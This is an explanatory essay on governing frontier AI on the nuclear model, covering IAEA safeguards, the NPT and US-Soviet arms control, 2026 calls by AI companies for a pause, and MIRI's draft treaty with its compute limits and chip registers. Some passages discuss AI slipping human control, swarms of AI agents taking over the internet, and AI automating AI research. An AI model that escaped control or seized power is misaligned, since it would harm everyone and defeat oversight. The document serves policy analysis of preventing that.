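# Treating AI as a nuclear-style technology: the case for an international treaty and the risk of lasting instability without one

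## What it means to treat AI like nuclear technology

The nuclear model of AI governance is the proposal that states should manage the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) roughly as they have tried to manage nuclear technology: by binding agreement, with inspections, and with control over the scarce equipment on which the rest depends. Researchers, campaigners and some heads of AI companies have put forward versions of it. In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, suggested an oversight body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based inspectorate that checks whether civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Supporters of a treaty want more than an agency. Their reasoning runs like this:

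1. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems existing at a given time, could cause a worldwide catastrophe.
2. Its development is concentrated. Few companies and countries can get the equipment, and whoever succeeds may gain great power over everybody else.
3. No company or state can contain the danger alone, because its own restraint does not restrain the others.
4. Rivalry keeps the danger alive. Each competitor has reason to press on for as long as the others might.
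5. States therefore need a binding treaty, and without one the danger has no natural end.

The list combines arguments from different writers, who rely on different steps. Step 4 rests on what strategists call a security dilemma, in which measures one state takes for its own safety make its rivals less safe, so they respond in kind. The last clause of step 5 is the stronger claim that instability will be indefinite, meaning that the dangerous rivalry has no built-in end and no party can stop it alone.

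The first four steps don't establish either half of step 5 on their own. Someone could accept all four and still expect mutual fear to restrain rivals, or think that one country should win the race and then set the terms. The conclusion also requires that states could write and enforce such a treaty, and that no lesser arrangement would hold. Much of the disagreement is about these two assumptions.

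The comparison with nuclear technology does not by itself favour a treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some propose an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI, others adopt deterrence theory, and others focus mainly on the safety rules for nuclear power stations. They often justify the comparison by the size of the possible harm, since nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent for a technology that puts the whole world at risk.

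### Frontier AI, superintelligence and compute

In its plainer sense, "frontier AI" means the most advanced systems at a given time, so a system at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Some researchers, followed by Hatz, define it as highly capable models that could pose a severe risk to public safety. That definition assumes step 1 of the argument by including the risk in the term's meaning, while the plainer sense leaves open whether the risk exists.

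Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it. Much of the fear in the treaty argument, and much of the advantage governments might hope for, concerns superintelligence more than the systems now on sale.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Engineers often count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for training language models is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A computer doing a trillion operations a second would take about 190,000 years to finish. Developers instead run many thousands of specialised chips at once,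 in buildings that use a lot of power, which is why people who want to control AI tend to start with the chips.

### Two meanings of "concentrated"

Step 2 uses one word for two different claims. The first is that few actors control the inputs needed to build frontier AI. Hatz describes a line of research, with Sastry and colleagues as its main example, that proposes to govern AI through its hardware because chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. Data and algorithms lack these properties. The second claim is that AI may concentrate power in its owner's hands. At the extreme, the owner would have a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.

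Concentrated inputs make a treaty more feasible, because inspectors would have a limited number of factories and data centres to watch. A treaty is also more urgent when power is concentrated, but harder to get, because the government that expects to come first gives up the most by signing.

If better methods let many groups train strong models on modest hardware, control over inputs would weaken, but the first group to reach superintelligence might still dominate the rest. Rules that limit the inputs to a few groups may also entrench those groups' power. Critics have long made the same complaint about the nuclear order, which restricts access to fissile material.

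### Why inspectors count uranium

Even a state with excellent physicists can't build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice that means highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the useful isotope, and raising that share to the 90% typical of weapons takes halls full of centrifuges. Plutonium forms in reactors, and extracting it from the spent fuel takes a heavily shielded chemical plant.

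Power stations, however, rely on much of the same machinery as weapons programs. An IAEA document from the 1960s, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), calls peaceful nuclear technology "closely coupled" with the production of weapons material. Iran, the current example, has stockpiled 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, according to IAEA figures in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

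Such estimates use the "significant quantity", which the IAEA (2015) defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, that is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A stockpile of 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities.

The IAEA's checks on this material are called safeguards. Their purpose is to verify that "nuclear material is not diverted from peaceful uses", according to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*. Safeguards rely mainly on bookkeeping. A plant declares what it holds, and inspectors add receipts to the opening stock, subtract shipments, and compare the result with what they measure on site. Any gap larger than measurement error needs an explanation. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. Inspectors also audit records,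 take environmental samples and compare buildings with their declared designs, according to an IAEA overview of the system. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran after inspections there had lapsed.

For a long time inspectors mostly checked what states chose to declare. In 1991 the IAEA uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1995, according to a timeline by the U.S. Department of Energy (2021), its board reaffirmed that safeguards should test whether declarations are complete as well as correct. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, now gives inspectors information about the whole fuel cycle, from mine to waste site, and access to any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours' notice. States can choose not to join the protocol.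 Nuclear Engineering International reported that 181 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force in 2023 and that 136 of them also had the protocol in force.

In 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). But the agency cannot compel anyone to comply. It reports violations to governments, and the United Nations Security Council decides whether to act.

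### The NPT bargain and the US-Soviet limits

Most safeguards exist because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. Under the treaty, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, keep them for the time being but commit to pursue disarmament. The other parties forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspection in return for that commitment and access to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

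The bargain is unequal by design. The five recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors only to facilities they choose, and their pledge to disarm has no deadline. In May 2026 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, warned them against assuming that others will keep their half of the deal regardless (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

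In US-Soviet arms control, by contrast, two countries that already had thousands of weapons agreed to cap or cut particular kinds, while other countries gave up nothing. The first agreements, in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers and restricted missile defences. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of ground-launched missiles. New START, which the US signed with Russia in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two sides monitored each other without an international agency, at first by satellite and later also with inspectors at each other's bases.

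An AI treaty would need elements of both US-Soviet arms control and the NPT. The United States and China lead the field, so they would be limiting each other, as Washington and Moscow did. Most other countries would be promising not to start, as under the NPT, and would want something in return. Proposals in Hatz's review draw on one model or the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues sketch an "NPT+" that combines limits on the spread of advanced AI with norms of use and shared benefits. Hickey draws lessons from the INF Treaty on distinguishing permitted systems from restricted ones. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is closest to the NPT exchange. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together withhold essential inputs from states that stay out.

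### What makes an agreement a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties essentially defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. Parties must carry it out in good faith, and a serious breach gives the others legal grounds to respond. Treaty status guarantees little else. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, bans an entire category of weapon but has no inspectorate.

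Supporters of an AI treaty want treaty-level governance, which means rules that bind states under international law, with ways to check compliance and respond to violations. Checking compliance is called verification, and it includes every method the parties use to find out whether the others are following the rules.

A declaration has none of this. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and issued a "Declaration toward Peace". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, found no specific arms reductions or timetable for negotiations in the declaration. Vladimir Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace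 declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and the five recognised nuclear powers affirmed it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Such statements can open a negotiation, but they don't oblige anyone to dismantle anything.

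A hotline between capitals is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding between rivals without shrinking their arsenals or limiting what they may build. It might prevent an accidental war. Voluntary codes set out good conduct and rely on goodwill for compliance. For example, governments that endorse the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, take on no legal duty.

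### The nuclear treaties in 2026

The nuclear arms control system that serves as the model is weakened. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) noted that the United States and Russia were without a bilateral limit on strategic arms for the first time in decades. They also mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

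When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, that Washington preferred a better agreement including China, and that the two were not talking. China has little reason to join such an agreement. It has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States each have more than 5,000, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that anyone can adapt the superpower style of arms control to three nuclear peers.

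The NPT's review conference, which normally meets every five years, ended on 22 May without a consensus document for the third time in a row. The conference president went through four drafts, and by the last he had dropped language on no first use, a successor to New START and moratoriums on producing fissile material, but the states still did not agree. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure to disputes among a handful of states, including Iran and the United States. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also faults the nuclear powers for resisting serious talk about disarmament.

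In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran had kept inspectors away from the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and its ambassador said safe access was physically impossible. A similar referral in 2006 led to a series of sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against, and because both can veto council resolutions, the Arms Control Association judged the council unlikely to act (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

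Some of these setbacks damage the idea of a treaty more than others. New START expired on schedule. The NPT has had no expiry date since its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995, and its obligations bind them whether or not a review conference agrees on a text. The Iranian case is more awkward for treaty supporters. Inspectors could say exactly what they were unable to verify, but the response depended on great powers that were on opposite sides of the dispute. An AI treaty with the same system of inspection and enforcement would depend on much the same powers.

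### Four positions, four questions

Treaty supporters argue that states need a binding agreement on the most capable AI, and that instability would continue without one. Supporters of deterrence expect threats to keep the situation stable instead. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, each state holds back because it expects rivals to sabotage any bid it makes for AI dominance. Advocates of a national lead want their own country to get ahead first and then negotiate from that position. A fourth group holds that AI is too unlike nuclear technology for the model to fit, because it is general-purpose software largely in private hands.

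Four questions divide them:

- How strong is the evidence that AI could cause a global catastrophe?
- Can inspectors monitor AI chips and training as they monitor uranium?
- Would rival governments sign such a treaty and stay in it, given that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy?
- Would a treaty limit concentrated power, or create it?

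## The case for a binding treaty on the most capable AI

Supporters of a treaty argue that companies cannot restrain each other and that one government can restrain only the companies within its reach, so governments have to act together. Events in 2026 offered a rough test of the first two claims. The heads of the leading companies asked for a slowdown, and the US government made one company take its best models off the market.

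### What the companies could do on their own

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Quartz quoted the company as wanting the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. In July more than a thousand employees of rival companies signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked Washington to support an international effort but, as Fortune (2026) noted, did not ask any company to slow down yet.

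The pressure they described is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer everyone to slow down. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff, and the danger remains because its competitors build the same systems some months later. If the others slow down, a company that keeps going gains ground on them.

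On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay calling for independent auditors, global cooperation on rules, and slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Isaac, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, 2026). He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

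Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies in a federal court in California. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors that leave customers worse off, and the plaintiffs argue that a pact to make AI progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" does that (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They would accept a company deciding by itself to slow down, or companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object when companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (complaint, quoted in Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

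Unless the government steps in, the plaintiffs would let a company slow down alone and lose ground to its competitors, but would forbid a coordinated slowdown, which might work. It is for the court to decide whether an essay and some approving posts amount to an agreement. In June, before the suit, Felstead (2026) had warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei saw the problem too and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that the companies need not wait for a waiver before they begin.

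A waiver would remove the legal obstacle, but the companies would still have no right to inspect one another, no penalty for a member that cheated, and no power over developers who stayed out. There is also some reason to doubt how far they would go. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Treaty supporters can argue that governments are needed whether or not the executives mean what they say, either to make a slowdown possible or to require one.

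### What one government could do

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials intervened over the models, Fable and Mythos, because they feared cyberattacks, and that they soon improvised again over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

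The order showed that a government hostile to AI regulation could still, without new legislation, stop a leading company from offering a finished product. It lasted 19 days. Anthropic kept the models throughout, so the order restricted who could use them but did not eliminate them. More importantly for the treaty argument, the Commerce Department has no such power over a company in China.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too and nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These are rough figures, and according to the paper, nobody knows how far the most advanced AI is from superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis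 and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has warned for over two decades that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

The US government accepts that restraint by one country is useless, but draws the opposite conclusion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that the United States could not stop because China would carry on, Axios reported. A country in that position can either race or persuade the others to stop too, and it has reason to choose persuasion only if it thinks racing is worse. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would make racing worse, since nuclear regulators take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The case for a treaty therefore depends heavily on how strong the evidence is for a figure like 10%.

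Governments reacted to Amodei's essay with suspicion. Donald Trump called the campaign for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option, as Hsiao reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026). A slowdown is unlikely to both favour China and contain it. Treaty supporters would answer both accusations with limits that apply equally to the United States and China and that each country can check.

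### The MIRI agreement: training, chips and research

Scher and colleagues drafted such a treaty in fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. They call it an agreement, but it is effectively a treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

The proposal defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a finished system for that ability, and developers can't reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. The proposal therefore limits compute as a stand-in for capability. It treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt at superintelligence, so that accusers don't have to prove intent.

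| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit code, data and expected compute beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

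Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about six times the computation allowed by the upper limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using such models, because anyone can already download many of them and no government could recall them all. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from making them much stronger.

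The rules on chips follow from the rules on training. The draft counts chips in units of Nvidia's H100. In training, at low numerical precision and with the chip busy half the time, an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. The draft exempts groups of up to 16 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, from monitoring on the grounds that this is slow enough.

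Any larger cluster would have to be housed in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would find all such clusters and register the location, type, number and serial numbers of their chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and permission, and broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction. Private owners would keep their property, and big data centres would remain where they are, though the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a monitored building and use it remotely.

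Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the coalition. The governing council could cap yearly production to stop any member from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing. If inspectors could not determine what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off. The system depends on inspectors being able to make that determination in most cases.

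Scher and colleagues propose restricting research, though they concede that this is normally a bad idea. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a job that takes 1,600 chips today would take about 20 in four years, close to the number that anyone may keep without supervision. Some advances come all at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed sevenfold by itself.

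The agreement would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on spreading training across many small sites, and on making AI chips more efficient. An international office would decide which of this research to ban and which to supervise. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted. Each government would punish violations at home, while American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors inside sensitive organisations. The top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff by the proposal's estimate, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

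Their precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The precedent is uncomfortable because in 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law is constitutional.

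### Who would decide, and who would enforce

MIRI has changed the institutions it proposes. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It with the same compute limits, proposed an International Superintelligence Agency. Its council would have had 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries, and would have decided most matters by majority. The later version by Scher and colleagues instead proposes an Executive Council that at first has two members, the United States and China, and acts only when they agree. A technical body under the council would keep the register of chips and propose new limits. In an emergency, its director could change the limits immediately for 30 days.

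The change should make the agreement easier to accept for the United States and China, whose participation it needs, but it weakens inspection. Any member could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have 24 hours to admit inspectors. But the council must approve the request unanimously, so either power could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the earlier draft, eight of 15 votes would have been enough to order one. Either power could also block a finding that it had broken the rules. To compensate, the draft has each of them run its own intelligence effort to monitor the other, and both promise not to conceal anything or interfere.

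In an ordinary dispute, the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions.

Article XII goes much further, allowing a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence to act without waiting for the council, whether or not the target had signed. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council should normally come first. After that, the draft authorises cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on the facilities. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the danger was over. It could not use the attack to take territory or topple a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

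The proposed legal basis for a strike is Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack, so justifying a strike on a country that had never joined the treaty would require a very broad reading of the text. The council would review each action afterwards, but it needs consensus, so a member that had ordered the strike could presumably veto any criticism of it.

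Between the United States and China, the agreement would depend largely on each side's fear of what the other might do. Scher and colleagues call deterrence core to the agreement's effectiveness, so they are closer to the supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction than they may seem. The treaty would add a limit that both sides had agreed in advance, and inspectors who could show that a country had not exceeded it. These additions matter because a government that can prove it has complied is less likely to be attacked by mistake.

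### Joining, leaving and the age of the numbers

Any state could join, and would have a strong reason to, because the draft would allow only members to own large clusters of AI chips or the factories that make them. Under the NPT, states similarly get access to peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for accepting inspection. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept the rules without signing, as it already accepts IAEA inspection of its nuclear plants through an arrangement with the United States.

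The agreement would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the limits, including a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend), a consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it would still be subject to Article XII after leaving. Scher and colleagues admit that it would be hard to hold a determined state to these exit terms, and mention North Korea, which left the NPT and built a bomb despite sanctions.

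MIRI doesn't expect governments to sign the whole treaty at once. Its *Summary* (2026), published in May, describes a gradual route that begins with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by secure lines between officials and advance notice of big training runs, and only then negotiated limits. The rest of the *Summary* restates the 2025 draft, with the same thresholds, 16-chip limit and two-member council. In July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated in the conference version of their paper that the plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective.

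If the threefold yearly gain in efficiency has continued, however, a developer who trained at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in December 2026 would get about what 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP achieved in August 2025, which is slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 used. The limit was set below that model's level to leave some margin, and by this calculation the margin is gone.

Another of the draft's assumptions has become doubtful more quickly. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, running the existing models did not seem likely to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that if AI could do a large part of AI research, governments would also have to control how people run models, by more invasive means, and they give this prospect as a reason to act early. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and in September OpenAI announced that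 it had created an "automated research intern". A government that took up the draft now would have to ask whether limits on training were enough, although neither development proves that the models can design their successors.

### How the other designs differ

An IAEA for AI would be the mildest option. Altman and his OpenAI colleagues had in mind a body that would inspect and audit projects above some level of capability or compute. Such a body checks compliance with rules that others have written, so its value depends on those rules. It could still be set up first, as the IAEA was in 1957, more than a decade before the NPT gave it most of its present work.

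An NPT for AI would limit who has the technology. The existing treaty forbids nuclear powers from passing on their weapons, but apart from a vague pledge to disarm, it doesn't limit their own arsenals. An exact copy would leave the United States and China free to race each other while everyone else promised to stay out, and treaty supporters worry most about that race. The NPT also hasn't fully stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, since three countries built them without joining and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues reply that the world has survived a few extra nuclear states, whereas a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. The first article of their proposed treaty therefore obliges members to stop development at home and at least not to obstruct reasonable efforts to stop it elsewhere.

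Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager propose international control, which would go beyond inspection. Under control of the kind proposed in the Baruch Plan, an international body would take over the dangerous activity itself and replace national projects. Whoever ran that body would then decide what to build and how fast. Scher and colleagues treat a joint world project as a rival to their plan when others propose it as a way to avoid racing now. But they also list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting their ban, so a joint project could follow the ban.

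In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed an international convention that would begin when AI development crossed a defined threshold. Governments would agree on the threshold in advance and negotiate the limits once they reached it, so they would have to commit to much less now. Scher and colleagues object to every plan to pause later because nobody can reliably tell when a system is about to become dangerous, and governments that notice a threshold only after crossing it may be too late. Meanwhile, chips would spread to more places. If Amodei's six-month figure was roughly right, diplomats would have little time to negotiate limits from scratch.

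Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. People who prefer Plan A to the MIRI draft disagree with MIRI mainly about how the restrictions should end. They would rather AI advance slowly under supervision than stop for thirty years and then leap ahead, and they complain that the MIRI draft has no exit plan. The draft's defenders reply that a coalition strong enough to impose a halt could also lift it gradually. The complaint is partly fair, because the draft lists conditions for ending the halt only as suggestions. Amendments also need consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in place after the other thought it safe to end.

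### Does every country have an interest in signing?

Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that it cannot control. If so, an AI treaty differs from most arms control, in which each side gives up weapons it would like to have, such as missiles.

This is hard to dispute as a statement about outcomes, but governments choose projects without knowing how they will turn out. No country has an interest in a reactor meltdown either, yet dozens have built reactors because they expected to avoid one.

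Suppose a government puts the chance of losing control in an all-out race at *p*. Let *L* be the loss if that happens, and let *G* be what the government expects to gain from the race, compared with a treaty that everybody keeps, if it does not happen. The government should prefer the treaty when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

If the loss is 20 times as large as the gain, the treaty is better when *p* is above 1/21 (just under 5%). A government that accepts the 10% figure should therefore sign, while one that puts *p* near zero should refuse as long as *G* is positive, even if it agrees that uncontrollable AI would be a disaster.

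The present US government looks like the second kind. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*, Trump said in September that "negative forces" were raising concerns about "things that won't happen". Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters", which implies an enormous prize for winning. Miotti's argument is unlikely to persuade a government that sees a tiny *p* and a huge *G*. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but they expect that leaders who understood the danger would change their minds. MIRI notes that political will often seems absent until a crisis or a near miss. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also thought serious cooperation unlikely before a major incident.

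A government that doubts the risk may still accept a treaty. If it expects to lose the race, its *G* is negative, since the race would leave it at the mercy of the winner. It should then want a treaty even if it dismisses the risk of extinction. Scher and colleagues similarly say that people who don't fear a loss of control may still support a halt because they worry about mass unemployment or war. The hardest government to persuade is one that doubts the danger and expects to win.

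A convention like MacAskill's might suit such a government better than an immediate ban, depending on its trigger. If the trigger were clear evidence that AI systems were escaping control, a sceptical leader would expect never to see it and could easily promise to attend. A trigger based on capability would be harder to accept, because the sceptic expects to reach that level first and benefit from it.

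## The case that instability would continue without a treaty

A government that stays outside a treaty has to accept whatever its rivals build. Treaty supporters think it could never be safe, however strong it became. Scientists first made this argument about the atomic bomb, before anyone had used one.

### The argument in 1945 and 1946

In June 1945, a group of scientists on the American bomb project sent *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes, Szilard and colleagues, 1945) to the Secretary of War. They considered two ways the United States might stay safe on its own. It could keep its methods secret, or build so many bombs that nobody would dare to attack.

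They argued that secrecy would fail within a few years because physicists everywhere knew the basic facts and Soviet scientists were good enough to work out the rest. Buying up the world's uranium would fail too, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and probably had its own. A bigger stockpile would not prevent a surprise attack and might provoke one, because a rival that feared being "outnumbered and outgunned" would have a reason to strike first.

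The group expected that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Franck and his colleagues thought a specific agreement against a nuclear arms race could work without a world government if it came with real controls, such as rationing uranium ore or accounting for every pound of it. Signatures alone would not be enough, because no nation could "stake its whole existence on trust in other nations' signatures". Without an agreement, the only protection they saw was to scatter American industry and city dwellers so widely that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking, which they admitted would be staggeringly difficult.

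The philosopher Bertrand Russell was writing about the bomb within three days of Hiroshima. In *The Atomic Bomb*, Russell (1945) wanted an international authority to own all the bombs and uranium, with enough troops to guard them. He feared this was utopian, since neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would give up the means of exterminating the other. He saw two worse ways to secure peace. The United States could use its temporary monopoly to disarm everyone else, with one or two short wars if necessary, or a single power might emerge from the next world war strong enough to dominate the rest. According to a chronology by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, he wrote in a letter that September that preventive war was the only way to save the world, but that he would never advocate it.

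The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, chaired by Albert Einstein, set out to raise a million dollars to inform the public of six "statements of fact", all printed in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946). The committee said that there was no defence against atomic bombs, that other nations could rediscover the secret processes, and that the only solution was international control and, ultimately, the end of war. Einstein (1947) repeated the first two points in a fundraising letter two months later, writing that "there is no secret and there is no defense".

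The scientists were right that secrecy would fail and that a race would follow. The committee's fifth statement, that atomic bombs would be used if war broke out and would surely destroy civilisation, has been less accurate. Nuclear powers have since fought wars in Korea, Vietnam and Ukraine without using nuclear weapons. Franck and his colleagues also expected American retaliation to be weak, because aircraft would have to carry the bombs. Submarines with nuclear missiles later made retaliation much more certain, which reduced the temptation to strike first.

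### Bostrom's general version

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the argument from bombs to technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, humanity will eventually reach capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition".

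That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require all states to cooperate, particularly where national security is involved. And people's motives vary so much that at least a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

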